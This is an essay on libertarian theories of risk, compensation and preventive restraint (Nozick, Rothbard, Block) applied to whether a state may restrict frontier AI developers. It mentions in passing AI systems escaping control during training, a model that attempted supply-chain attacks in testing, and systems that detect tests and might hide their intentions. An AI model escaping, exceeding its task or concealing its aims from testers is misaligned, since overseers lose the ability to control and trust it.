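If the company has to compensate only actual victims, it will never pay anything. There is a 99.9% chance that the project harms no one, and a 0.1% chance that it kills everyone, in which case no one would be left to claim, award or pay compensation. The rule therefore amounts to unconditional permission and gives the company no financial reason to take care.

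Nozick saw that payment after death does little for the person who died, so he proposed letting people sell the right to any posthumous award, while they are alive, to an investor who buys many such rights. A 0.1% chance of a $10 million award would be worth up to $10,000. This works for railway accidents because the investor, the railway and the courts all survive the crash. But no investor would pay for a claim on human extinction, which would fall due only when the investor was dead and the debtor no longer existed. A smaller catastrophe would leave claimants but still no one able to pay them. If a tenth of humanity died, awards of $10 million each would total $8 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year.

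The rule that the company must pay everyone exposed avoids this, because people are paid while they are still alive to spend the money. Nozick finds the rule plausible if exposing people to a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because it frightens them. His main worry is the enormous cost of working out who has endangered whom and by how much. This is less of a problem for frontier AI than for everyday life, since a few companies would be paying everybody else and nobody would have to offset billions of small debts against each other. But the total would be vast even at $10,000 per person, and some people would refuse any price. Paying them anyway would force a sale on terms set by the buyer or an official, which is what Nozick objected to in the land example.

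He also says that people who received such payments could pool them to compensate the actual victims in full. Pooling works for dangers such as car accidents, which harm only some members of the group, but not for a danger that kills everyone at once, because nobody would be left to compensate.

Nozick discusses a cheaper arrangement, proposed by the legal philosopher Charles Fried. People might agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each gains the freedom to drive or build in exchange for tolerating other people's driving and building. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk has had little of the benefit. Nearly everyone is in a similar position with AI, because most people will never train a frontier model and so gain nothing from permission to do so. They may gain from the products, but accepting the risk in exchange for products is a different bargain,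 which nobody has asked them to accept.

Of the three rules, only forbidding the project is meant to prevent the deaths. The drawback is that in 999 cases out of 1,000 the state stops a company that would have hurt nobody. The considerations from the start of the chapter still favour forbidding it, because no payment could make up for the deaths, the danger would frighten people who knew of it, and the company cannot get their consent. They do not favour forbidding every act with a remote chance of killing, since Nozick allows that people do not fear a harm that is improbable enough. In practice this gives a rough threshold, which the formula did not, but the threshold depends on how improbable a harm must be before people stop fearing it.

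### What the public owes to people it stops

Nozick is undecided on whether the state may also forbid a risky act simply because the person doing it could not pay for the damage. Almost everything people do slightly increases someone's risk, and a society that punished every uninsured risk would hardly have a presumption in favour of liberty. Yet he also asks why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom. The problem is acute for AI because no company could pay compensation for everyone's death. A strict ban on risks that the actor could not pay for would therefore forbid any project with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, so the threshold problem would return for a rule based on ability to pay. Requiring insurance up to some limit would be a milder response.

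Nozick illustrates the burden of a ban with an epileptic driver, who might drive for a lifetime and never hit anyone. Forbidding him to drive makes other people safer on average, but leaves him paying for taxis in a society built around cars. Nozick proposes a *principle of compensation*: people who forbid an act that only might harm them must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. The public may therefore take away the driver's licence but should help pay for his taxis. One objection is that the public either has a right to stop him and owes him nothing, or has no such right and should leave him alone. Nozick replies that the public's right to stop him may depend on compensating him.

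The principle does not require compensation for everyone who is forbidden to act. Someone who stops a stranger from playing Russian roulette on him owes the stranger nothing. Residents near a factory also owe the owner nothing for blocking an efficient but very risky manufacturing process, even though the owner loses money and the process might have run for years without harming anyone. Why should the driver be compensated and not the manufacturer?

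Nozick first distinguishes the driver from the manufacturer by noting that nearly everyone drives, whereas hardly anyone uses the dangerous process. He then sees that this depends on how the act is described, because using the process is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does. His better answer compares each person's position under a ban with the normal situation. The driver loses something that most people have, while the manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can still run the factory in another way, as his competitors do. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, the neighbours might owe him compensation.

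Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, distinguishes cases by the person's reason for the risky act. A roulette player who threatens to play only so that people will pay him to stop is owed nothing. Someone with an independent reason for the act is owed compensation for any disadvantage. Handfield argues that Nozick must measure this disadvantage objectively, because Nozick thinks the protection firm need not compensate a vigilante who loves hunting criminals for the lost thrill. By the same standard, AI researchers could not demand compensation for losing the excitement of their work.

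On these tests, a large company training a frontier model is like the factory owner. It has its own reasons for the project, so it is not a blackmailer, but few others do anything similar and it can sell safer products instead. If the project is dangerous enough to forbid, the public owes the company nothing for lost profits. A company that threatened to build a dangerous system just to be paid not to would be like the roulette player. Ordinary users and small firms are more like the epileptic driver. If a rule barred someone from AI tools that everyone else used at work, because that person was unusually likely to misuse them, it would take away a normal means of earning a living, and a follower of Nozick should want the public to compensate that person.

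All this assumes that someone has already established that the process is "very risky". Nozick gives no figure for the factory's risk, so his example shows who bears the cost of a justified ban, but not that a 0.1% risk justifies one.

### Warren, Mack and the dispute over what rights are

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick gives up the rights he started with in this chapter without acknowledging it. If rights are absolute, crossing a person's boundary is permissible only with that person's consent. Many natural-rights theorists allow exceptions when someone cannot consent (such as a passenger who faints on an aeroplane), when moral catastrophe is imminent, and when a minor crossing avoids a worse one. Warren calls rights with these exceptions *bounded absolute rights*. Nozick's principles about risk and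 compensation add further exceptions in ordinary circumstances, and Warren calls the rights that remain merely *restricted*.

The objection is that the new exceptions have no natural limit. Warren quotes Rothbard's warning that once fear of risky activities can justify force, "the sky is the limit", and notes that Nozick lets the protection firm stop procedures whose reliability is simply unknown. Applied to technology, that permission would cover almost every new invention. Libertarians also have reason to doubt the idea of fair compensation, because someone other than the owner has to set the price. Warren concludes that Nozick's justification of the state fails. Roark (2007) had reached the same conclusion in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, arguing that the protection firm violates people's rights to defend themselves and recover what others owe them.

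Warren would replace most talk of risk with the ordinary idea of an aggressive action. A householder may use force against an armed robber who is breaking in, but not against known robbers who meet for pizza, even though the meeting raises the chance of a robbery. This clear distinction would permit force against a scientist who is trying to destroy the world. But Warren admits that it does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A company that trains a risky model in the hope of curing diseases resembles someone running such an experiment far more than it resembles the robber.

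That leaves the exception for catastrophe, which Warren illustrates with a Professor Evil whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to allow even this exception. Those who allow it must still decide whether a 0.1% chance of extinction counts as imminent catastrophe, so they also face the problem of setting a threshold. Those who reject it, and who also insist that force may answer only aggression, must let the company proceed at a 0.1% risk and apparently at 50% too. The left-wing anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, whom Warren quotes against Nozick, thought that consistent absolute rights would leave people unable to act at all. Nozick's compromise may be unprincipled, but the purer positions seem either to forbid ordinary acts such as making toast or to permit people to impose grave risks on others as long as they mean well.

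Warren's verdict on the state matters less to the AI question, since Nozick lets anyone stop a high-risk act in self-defence.

In an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the philosopher Eric Mack reads the same material more favourably. Mack finds three levels of risk in it. People must tolerate the lowest, may forbid the highest outright, and may stop a risk in the middle if they pay the person they stop. Mack's example is a huge dead tree with a 10% chance of falling on the house next door in a storm. That risk may be too low to make the tree's owner bear the whole cost of removal but too high for the neighbour to have to live with, so the neighbour may insist on removal and pay some or all of the bill.

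This attractive result answers the charge that Nozick must either forbid everything or permit everything, but it leaves open where the levels begin. If the tree would do $100,000 of damage to the house, the expected loss is $10,000, the same as each person's expected loss from a 0.1% risk of death at the US agencies' figure. The AI project would belong in the middle with the tree if judged by expected loss alone, but with the risks that people may forbid outright if judged by whether anyone can repair the damage. The practical difference may be small, since if Nozick is right about the factory, the public would not have to replace the developer's lost profits even in the middle case.

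Mack also points to a right to reassurance. On this reading, the protection firm may require a rival to show that its procedures are not much riskier than the firm's own, and may treat a rival that refuses inspection as unreliable, even if the rival is safe. The firm must compensate the rival for this control. Nozick applied the idea to private justice, but it extends quite naturally to a developer when no one knows how dangerous its system is. It would support compulsory safety tests, which restrict the developer much less than a ban and would help establish which level of risk the project falls under. Rothbard's complaint applies here too, though, unless there is already some evidence of danger.

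Having several developers raises a further difficulty. Nozick accepts that many acts may each be safe enough while the total is not, but he denies that a group has any rights beyond those its members hold individually. Nobody is therefore entitled to choose which developers may continue. The developers could agree to share out a limited number of permits, but each would do better by staying out and letting the others cut back. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, attributes this kind of problem to Nozick's treatment of each risky act as an isolated transaction between two people. Rabinowitz would have democratically selected rule-makers set public rules on who may impose which risks, and thinks that even a minimal state could work this way. The argument about accumulated danger fits AI well, but Rabinowitz also relies on the claim that everyone both creates and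 bears risks, which is true of drivers and hardly true of frontier AI.

Mack, though sympathetic to Nozick, worries about who would apply the public rules. Nozick's protection firm decides whether would-be competitors are reliable enough to enter its own market, and Mack expects it to use that power for profit. Nozick provides no constitution or separation of powers to restrain it. A government that licensed AI developers while building its own AI systems, or while depending on one favoured company for them, would face the same temptation.

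## Whether the state may act before anyone has done wrong

In the 0.1% example, the project itself was dangerous, and people could die without anyone making another choice. Real dangers from AI often depend on later choices. A company trains a system and later decides whether to release it, and then a customer decides what to do with it. Officials who step in during training use force against people who have done nothing wrong yet and perhaps never will.

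### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard gave the strictest answer. In chapter 12 of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), which Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense* reprints, he allows defensive violence only against an actual invasion of person or property or a direct threat of one. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown by an overt act. A robber who draws a gun and demands a wallet meets this standard even if he never fires. But for Rothbard, someone who shoots a man across the street for giving him an angry look is himself the criminal. According to Mises Wire, many libertarians "begin to get confused" when distinguishing a mere threat from an immediate one.

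Rothbard defends the test because he thinks looser ones have no stopping point. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that alcohol made people more likely to commit crimes, so banning it defended everyone else. By the same logic, he points out, the state could force everyone to take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and irritable people commit more crimes. Once vague future threats count, "all manner of tyranny becomes excusable". In unclear cases, he says, whoever wants to use force must prove that the aggression has begun.

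In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard borrows a more exact test from the legal theorist Randy Barnett. Unless an attack is certain, force may be used only against someone who specifically intends a crime, and whose act goes beyond "mere preparation" and does something substantial to bring the crime about. Under this test, force may not be used against an act merely because it is risky.

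This gives an AI developer an almost complete defence. Training a model is preparation at most, and the company doesn't intend to kill anyone. People who debate AI risk from a libertarian standpoint have concluded from Rothbard's passage that building the system violates nobody's rights, because extinction is a vague and future threat. Some of them count this against his theory of rights and still think somebody should stop the developer.

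Rothbard anticipates the objection that his rule makes people wait too long to act. He replies that life is always risky, and that letting people strike earlier only shifts the risk onto those whom nervous defenders attack by mistake. This is a fair reply when two armed neighbours distrust each other, because striking too early and waiting too long do about equal harm. With AI, a mistaken shutdown costs a company money and may delay some cures, while waiting too long could kill everyone. Rothbard would reject this comparison because he thinks risk is subjective and nobody can add up different people's risks, but by that reasoning nobody could say that a ban on drunk driving makes the roads safer.

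*Rothbard on Self-Defense and War* (Gordon, 2014) reports a similar objection from the classical liberal legal scholar Richard Epstein, who warned that by the time a direct threat appears "it may be too late". Epstein was calling for immediate strikes on groups such as ISIS, so the example also illustrates Rothbard's worry about where such arguments lead.

Rothbard applies the same standard to invisible dangers. Radio waves cross everyone's land, but he would not restrict transmitters unless someone proved beyond reasonable doubt that particular waves had harmed a particular victim. A critic at Econlib objects that these requirements cancel in practice the absolute right against pollution that Rothbard claims to defend. The objection is stronger for a catastrophe that can happen only once, since there are no earlier victims to study.

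### Nozick's further decision

Nozick also wants to protect people who have not yet done wrong, but he draws the line in a different place. In chapter 6 he compares two cases involving countries X and Y. In the first, Y is growing stronger and might attack X within ten years. In the second, Y has built a new weapon that may or may not work, has committed itself to using it within a week, and has started the countdown. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Y attacks in the first case and a 5% chance that the weapon works in the second. Nozick thinks X may attack to stop the countdown but may not attack Y merely for growing stronger, so probability cannot explain the difference.

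Nozick's explanation is that once the countdown is running, Y need do nothing more, and if the weapon works, the conquest will be Y's act. A country that is only arming still has to decide to attack. He suggests the principle that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. An act that can do harm without a further wrong decision may be prohibited if it makes a rights violation probable enough, so the principle doesn't replace the threshold that he failed to find in chapter 4.

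As first stated, the principle would protect someone who publishes the plans of a bank's alarm system. The plans help burglars, but they do no harm unless a reader decides to steal. Nozick thinks the clearest candidates for a ban are acts that could have no purpose except to help criminals. He then wonders whether any such acts exist, because one can always imagine an eccentric with an innocent motive, and he does not settle the question.

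Nozick also offers stricter and looser versions of the principle, which differ in how long the state must wait. Suppose a man decides to kill his business partner, buys a gun to do it, drives to the partner's office and aims. (The example is not Nozick's.) Under the loosest version, the state may forbid any wrong decision and the acts that carry it out, so the police may stop him at the gun shop. Under a stricter one, it may forbid only the last wrong decision needed for the harm, which is probably the decision to fire. Under the strictest, the police must wait until he passes the last clear point at which he could still change his mind. Nozick does not choose among them, because every version supports his immediate conclusion that a protection firm may not stop people from joining a rival.

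### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control resembles the countdown, because once a company is running a system it cannot control, people can die without anyone at the company making another decision. If the system could escape from the company's computers during training, the countdown starts when training does. If the system is dangerous only after release, training looks more like arming, and one might expect Nozick to require the state to wait until the company decides to release it.

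Under Nozick's principle, whether the state may act early depends on whether releasing the AI system would be a decision to do wrong. He asks whether an act would still be dangerous if the person would never choose to do wrong later. A peaceful country's arming is not dangerous by this test, because the country will never attack. A well-meaning developer's work may still be dangerous, because the developer could release a deadly system while honestly believing it to be safe. Its good intentions then give it no protection, and the state could treat everything from training onwards as one dangerous process. Nozick doesn't discuss such a case, but his principle seems to give people who might choose evil more protection from state intervention than people who might make a terrible mistake.

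An AI system that escapes does so, in some sense, by its own decision, but this is not the kind of further decision that protects the developer. One could argue that it is, because the system might have behaved well, just as Y might have stayed at peace. But Y's choice matters because X would be attacking Y for something Y had not chosen. An AI developer in this position has already made all its choices. Even if AI systems were responsible agents, the system's guilt would not excuse the developer.

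In *Causation and Aggression*, Kinsella and Tinsley (2004) give the example of a man who steers a tank by remote control into his neighbour's house and kills the neighbour. The tank turns out to have had an operator inside, who watched on a screen which buttons the man pressed and drove accordingly. Kinsella and Tinsley hold the man equally guilty with or without the operator, because he used the tank as a "black box" to get what he wanted. They likewise hold a terrorist responsible for sending a letter bomb by an unsuspecting courier, since if every later choice broke the chain of causes, the victim would have committed suicide by opening the letter.

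Their theory still gives the developer a defence, because they hold that aggression must be intentional. The man with the remote control wanted to destroy the house. They also use a case from the legal philosopher Adolf Reinach, in which someone sends an enemy into a forest hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. They hold that the sender killed his enemy only if he knew exactly where and when the lightning would strike, because certain knowledge counts as intent and mere hope does not. A developer who hopes for cures and accepts a 0.1% chance of disaster neither knows that disaster will happen nor wants it to, so on this view the developer is at most negligent.

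In cases of misuse, the version of Nozick's principle that protects the alarm plans also protects the developer, because a model that can explain how to spread a pathogen hurts nobody until a customer decides to spread one. However, Nozick's later wording covers only wrongs that the agent himself might go on to commit. If the principle is limited to those, it doesn't settle whether the state may restrict a developer because of what other people will do.

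In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, more than the chance that a system goes "rogue". If Nielsen is right, the broad reading would shield developers from intervention against much of the danger.

The case against the developer is stronger if it knows what a particular buyer is planning. Nozick writes that responsibility is "not a bucket", and that one person's responsibility for a crime need not reduce another's, so two people who commit a murder together may each receive the full punishment. Rothbard would not punish a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot, since each rioter chooses freely, but he would punish someone who planned the crimes with the others. Kinsella and Tinsley think even the speaker may be guilty if he used the crowd as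 a means to commit the crimes. All of them could condemn a company that joined a customer's plan to start an epidemic. A company that knew of the plan but did not care, and made the sale anyway, is a harder case, at least for Rothbard.

A company with a hundred million customers can be almost sure that a few will attempt a crime with its product, but this is different from knowing what a particular buyer plans to do. If statistical knowledge amounted to intent, every carmaker would share the guilt of drivers who use its cars in crimes. The argument supports a duty to turn away buyers who the company knows are planning a crime, but it doesn't show that selling to the public is a form of attack.

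### Preventive restraint and its price

At the end of chapter 6, Nozick discusses *preventive restraint*, which means restricting people to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights. His examples include detention, curfews, weekly visits to an official and gun-control laws. A licensing rule for AI developers would also count.

Libertarians might condemn all such measures because they stop people who may turn out to be harmless. Nozick replies that nobody who accepts a legal system can use this argument. On his account, states ban private punishment because it is risky, and the ban also stops people who would have punished the right culprit fairly, so the legal system itself rests on prevention. He acknowledges in a note, crediting Alan Dershowitz, that there might be a different reason for the ban. Nozick's reply also has no force against an anarchist like Rothbard.

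Even if some prevention is acceptable, the further-decision principle forbids restraining a person when the feared harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has not made. Nozick sees a possible exception for people whom others regard as "mechanisms now set into operation", unable to decide against the wrong. Few libertarians would want officials to describe a human being that way, but it is a natural description of software. Nozick would therefore have little objection to confining an AI system to an isolated computer, unless the system has rights of its own.

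The principle of compensation applies here too, since the person restrained might never have hurt anyone. For people in preventive detention, Nozick imagines a guarded resort with hotels and sports facilities, and suggests that the public could be sure it was paying enough only when some people tried to get in. He uses the example to show supporters of detention what it would cost, not to propose such resorts, and he concludes that little preventive restraint, if any, is legitimate. A pause in AI training would cost much less by this standard, because the company is in the factory owner's position.

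The public could try paying dangerous people to accept restraint. Nozick objects that each of them is the only seller of his own restraint and can charge a monopoly price. But if the aim is only to bring the total danger below some level, the public needn't pay everyone, and the people it might pay have some reason to undercut one another. A government could in principle invite AI developers to bid for payments to stop development, but with only a few companies at the frontier, the bidding would not be very competitive.

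### When a reasonable person is nearly certain

Suppose a woman overhears her neighbour telling a friend that he means to poison her. She sees a package of strychnine arrive at his house. Then she gets hold of his diary, where he has recorded her daily routine and considered when to put the poison in her food. Under Rothbard's test she might have to wait, because the neighbour has not yet touched the food. Barnett's formula makes an exception for certainty, and she is nearly certain. Nozick's principle lets her act now, because buying the poison was a planned step towards murder. Many libertarians would agree that she may use proportionate force once a reasonable person with her evidence would be almost sure of an attack, though she would be wiser to take the evidence to a court.

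The argument can also cover a neighbour who means no harm. He is building a nuclear reactor at home, or breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria for research, and he trusts his precautions far more than anyone else does. If a reasonable person would be confident that the project was likely to cause serious harm, the people next door may stop him too. As with Mack's right to reassurance, he could satisfy them by publishing his precautions and admitting inspectors, so something like a regulator could develop from the right of self-defence.

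The woman is nearly certain that a man will try to kill her, whereas the people near the reactor are confident only that there is some probability of disaster. They could be completely sure that the project carries a 5% risk and still face the threshold problem of whether a 5% risk justifies force.

Rothbard rejects the reasonable-person standard altogether. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plain-clothes policeman who had come to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but the appeals court reversed the decision because the shopkeeper's mistake was reasonable. Rothbard sides with the jury, since the policeman had not attacked anyone. He would hold the police to the same rule and treat them as criminals if they used force on a suspect who was not later proven guilty. The threat of punishment might make officials careful about raiding an AI company.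 But no court could easily tell whether they had been right, because if they stopped a system in time, nobody would see what it would have done.

A customer's conversations and purchases might be as good evidence as the strychnine and the diary, but they would justify force only against the customer. Forecasts are not good enough to justify force against a developer. The forecasting panel's highest median, 10%, is far from certainty and covers the whole industry. Better evidence would be repeated tests in which a particular system tried to escape human control and defeated the safeguards meant to stop it, along with proof that the developer knew this and intended to release it anyway. The supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra attempted in testing are evidence of this kind, but they show a system exceeding its task, which is far less serious than attempting mass killing. A refusal to allow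 inspections would be weaker evidence, because a company may refuse in order to guard against theft.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, yet accepts that current systems are not deadly on that scale. He also explains that better evidence might not arrive in time, because recent systems can often tell when they are being tested, and a much more capable one might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. This weakens the case for waiting until an attack is imminent. We usually lose little by waiting and may learn that force is unnecessary, but waiting makes much less sense if it gives up the last chance of defence. Nozick considered a rival protection firm that might become too strong to resist. He thought others must let it grow if it had good reasons and no commitment to do wrong, but he was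 not considering a rival that might kill everyone by accident.

Even if near-certain harm justifies defence, Yudkowsky argues that a private attack on an AI laboratory would not work. Other companies would buy the same chips and carry on, and closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims. Libertarians can accept this argument, because force that cannot avert a threat is not defence. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The treaty would be backed by force that people can predict and avoid.

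Such a treaty goes well beyond what the poisoning case justifies. The woman may restrain the man who is planning to kill her, but the treaty would also restrain careful developers, no one of whom is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters therefore need both the right of self-defence and an argument about dangers that many people create together.

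## Private weapons of mass destruction and the comparison with frontier AI

Someone who keeps an atomic bomb at home has attacked nobody, so Rothbard's overt-act test seems to protect him until he moves to detonate it. Few libertarians are happy with that result. If a night-watchman state may confiscate the bomb, then at least one object is dangerous enough to ban before its owner misuses it, and the reasons for banning it may also apply to frontier AI.

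In *A Dissenting View on Guns*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman imagines a scientist, Bobby, who builds a working bomb in his garage from honestly acquired materials and hangs it over the fireplace as a trophy, with no plans to use it. Freiman thinks Bobby clearly may not keep it, because the risk to others is too great. Yet the usual libertarian arguments for gun rights all seem to protect him. The bomb is his property, it would deter burglars if he put a sign on the lawn, and it would deter a tyrannical government at least as well as a pistol would. Freiman concludes that these arguments cannot settle the law on rifles either, and that costs and benefits should. A rights theorist who wants to ban the bomb but keep the rifle legal has to find some other difference between them.

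### Weapons that nobody can aim

In a 1963 essay excerpted in Mises Daily's *A Libertarian Theory of War*, Rothbard argues that nobody may ever use violence against innocent people, even in self-defence. If Smith robs Jones, Jones may chase him but may not bomb a building full of bystanders or fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. An archer or a rifleman can follow this rule by aiming at the criminal, but anyone who sets off a nuclear bomb breaks it, except in the very unlikely case that everybody over a vast area is a criminal. Rothbard concludes that the "very existence" of such weapons is wrong and calls nuclear disarmament the highest political good.

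Rothbard shows that nobody could rightfully detonate the bomb, but it doesn't follow that hanging it over a fireplace violates anyone's rights. His main targets were governments, which keep bombs in order to threaten people. Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* develops this point against Bertrand Lemennicier, who argued that wars would become rarer as more countries got the bomb, and who put the probability of nuclear use below 0.45%. It replies that a government uses its warheads whenever they frighten somebody into giving way, just as a robber uses a gun without firing it. That is a good answer about governments, which advertise their arsenals, but it doesn't cover Bobby, whose neighbours may not know he has a bomb.

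Some anarchists want a nuclear deterrent. Joseph Michael Newhard argues that a stateless society which disarmed on principle might not survive, and that its members need not extend the ban on aggression to people living under states. The economist Robert Murphy (2017), in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, answers that a nuclear strike on a foreign city would break even this relaxed rule, because it would also kill infants and visiting anarchists. Murphy expects insurance companies to pay for missile defences and for bounties on invading tanks and helicopters, all of which can be aimed at the attackers.

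### Population density

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turn Rothbard's remark into a test under which people may own a weapon if they could, in principle, confine its damage to aggressors. Bazookas, tanks and battleships pass. A missile that lands in random places fails, although the test doesn't require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has. A hydrogen bomb also fails anywhere on Earth, and Block and Block treat keeping one there as an offence in itself.

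Whether an owner can confine the damage depends on how close other people are, so they propose that the more crowded a place is, the weaker its legal weapons must be. If 1,000 people lived evenly spread over Jupiter, each could keep an atomic bomb in the basement. In the Sahara, an atomic bomb's fallout would still reach a few innocent people, but a large stock of TNT might be legal. In a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, even a pistol might be illegal.

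Bobby could say that he keeps his bomb to shoot down meteors, a purely defensive use. Block and Block accept this in principle, but only if he also owns a rocket that can deliver the bomb. Such a rocket costs billions of dollars, so almost no one with a bomb in the basement would qualify. They would let an art lover who only wants to look at a bomb own the empty casing.

The owner of a nuclear power station could not confine the damage from an explosion either. Block and Block would keep power stations legal because they are not weapons, and would allow aircraft, laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses and roofless baseball stadiums for the same reason. When people disagree about whether something is a weapon, Block and Block give more weight to the opinion of those it threatens than to the owner's. They argue that a man who shoots an actor for rushing at him with a rubber knife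 and shouting "Kill!" acts in self-defence, because the attack looked real to him. This rule would let nervous residents ground every aircraft by calling it a weapon, so Block and Block add that no reasonable person would call it one.

Block and Block admit that there is no real solution to the problem of deciding when an unfinished bomb should be banned. Suppose a bomb is complete except for its trigger, which is kept some distance away. If that distance is an inch, a sneeze might set the bomb off, but a determined person could also fetch the trigger from a mile away. A law that also banned the separate parts would end up forbidding people to stockpile copper and zinc. Block and Block can only suggest relying on context and the judgement of a reasonable person.

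### Is owning a bomb an act?

Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, deny that owning anything can violate a right. They argue that libertarian rights forbid acts, while possession is a status, a relation between a person, a thing and everybody else. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but a buyer who does it in secret threatens nobody, because a threat has to be communicated. Acquiring it is not an attack in progress either. They compare this to the case of a man who has beaten his wife and will very probably do it again. On their view, she cannot claim self-defence if she kills him in his sleep, because he is not attacking her at that moment.

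In *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* (Block, 2023), Walter Block insists that possessing a nuclear weapon itself violates rights. He gives the examples of a thief holding stolen goods and a kidnapper whose victim is already in the basement, both of whom are committing a crime through possession alone. He also thinks a battered wife may kill her husband if she has no other way to stop the beatings, and that a city dweller whose neighbor keeps a nuclear bomb in the basement is in imminent danger if anyone is.

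Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, answer that on this account a kidnapper who locked the door and then died would still be kidnapping for as long as the victim stayed inside. They say the crime is the act of locking the victim up, and only its effects continue. They also accuse Block of assuming what he has to prove about imminence.

They may be right about what an act is, but force can be justified even when no one is acting. Rescuers may break down the basement door whether the kidnapper is awake, asleep or dead, because the victim is still a captive. Likewise, neighbours could remove a bomb without showing that Bobby is doing anything, if being in danger gives them a claim to have it removed. Whether it does is Nozick's threshold problem again.

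Fegley and Dominiak are more persuasive about fear. If frightened neighbours decide what counts as a threat, then a neighbour they call Karen may ban an ordinary semi-automatic rifle such as the AR-15. Karen already has to trust the rifle's owner not to hit bystanders, and avoiding detonating a bomb takes much less skill. They also point out that Block and Block otherwise follow Rothbard and refuse to excuse reasonable mistakes, so the man who shot the actor should be guilty. Block replies that a rifle can be aimed at a criminal, whereas a bomb kills everyone for miles around. This is a real difference, but it makes both Karen's fear of the rifle and the neighbours' fear of the bomb irrelevant, so Block can keep the test of confinement if he gives up the test of fear.

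The last dispute is about population density. Fegley and Dominiak argue that libertarians should ask who owns the land and what rules the owner has set. However crowded a nightclub is, its owner decides whether guests may bring pistols. Block says he was thinking of the people next door, who are entitled to sleep whatever the club's rules on noise. The 2025 reply argues that it matters who settled the land first. Suppose a settler openly displays a bomb on an empty planet, and others who know about it later build a city within range. Because the settler was there first, they cannot demand that he disarm, however many of them there are.

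### Neighbours, insurers and the right to own a bomb

On Earth, the same reasoning leads to something close to a ban. Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* applies it to Bobby. An airport built on empty land acquires the right to make noise, so people who move in later cannot complain, but an airport built near existing houses must buy that right from their owners. Bobby must therefore either live far enough away that an accident would affect nobody else or buy permission from everyone within range. That would be prohibitively expensive in any city, while a rifle owner can store a rifle safely next door to other people. This answers Freiman without treating possession as aggression. However, it adopts Freiman's assumption that a stored bomb is very dangerous, so it still requires a judgement about how much risk is too much.

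Anarcho-capitalists have to restrain Bobby without a state. In *Chaos Theory*, Murphy admits to feeling "a bit silly" defending a right to stockpile atomic weapons in the basement. In the society Murphy describes, people let a stranger onto their land because an insurer has promised to pay for any harm he does. An insurer that had promised $10 million for each person a client killed would want to know which weapons the client kept at home. At that rate, a bomb that killed a million people would cost the insurer $10 trillion, so insurers would presumably refuse to cover Bobby. Landlords and shopkeepers could then turn him away.

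Fegley and Dominiak likewise rely on insurers and covenants, in which the residents of a community agree on which weapons to allow. These arrangements would put pressure on anyone who wants to live among other people, but not on a recluse or someone who intends to die in the explosion. Block adds that one community could keep its bomb a foot from the next community's border. Another anarchist writer in Mises Wire expects the law of a stateless society to treat possession of such weapons as a tort or a crime, which means using force against the owner after all.

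A few libertarians defend Bobby. In *From Slingshot to Nukes*, Watner argues that people own what they make by their own labour from resources they honestly acquired, including a bomb. Watner thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone could use the bomb defensively, since people may own things they never use. The owner is responsible for handling it safely, as with a car or a knife. Watner also reports the newspaper writer Vin Suprynowicz's argument that the American government has only the powers that individuals delegated to it, so individuals must have had the right to own nuclear weapons, since the government has them.

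Watner's comparison with a car fails on the most important point, because a careless driver can usually pay for the damage and Bobby could not. Suprynowicz's argument can also be reversed. If no individual may own a weapon that kills indiscriminately, then nobody could have delegated that right to the government, so the government may not own one either. Rothbard would accept that conclusion, but someone who defends a minimal state with a nuclear deterrent could not.

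### How far frontier AI resembles a bomb

The case against Bobby's bomb draws on its indiscriminate and irreversible effects, its lack of any defensive use on Earth, and the fact that an empty casing would serve almost any innocent purpose just as well. Some people think frontier AI is similar enough to be treated the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly calls it deeply confused to go to war over Iran's nuclear programme while treating the next superweapon as an ordinary matter of private property.

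The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), mainly because a bomb does one thing, whereas AI has thousands of innocent uses throughout the economy. He likens AI instead to industrialisation, which also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear bombs. Free societies responded by restricting the dangerous uses, not by letting the government requisition any factory it liked. Patel would likewise ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks.

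Patel is surely right about AI as a whole. But governments that left chemical factories in private hands still banned private citizens from owning nerve gas, without waiting for somebody to release it. A particular AI model could likewise be more like the nerve gas than the factory. Patel also makes an exception, saying it would be unacceptable for a company to be private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might take over the world with them.

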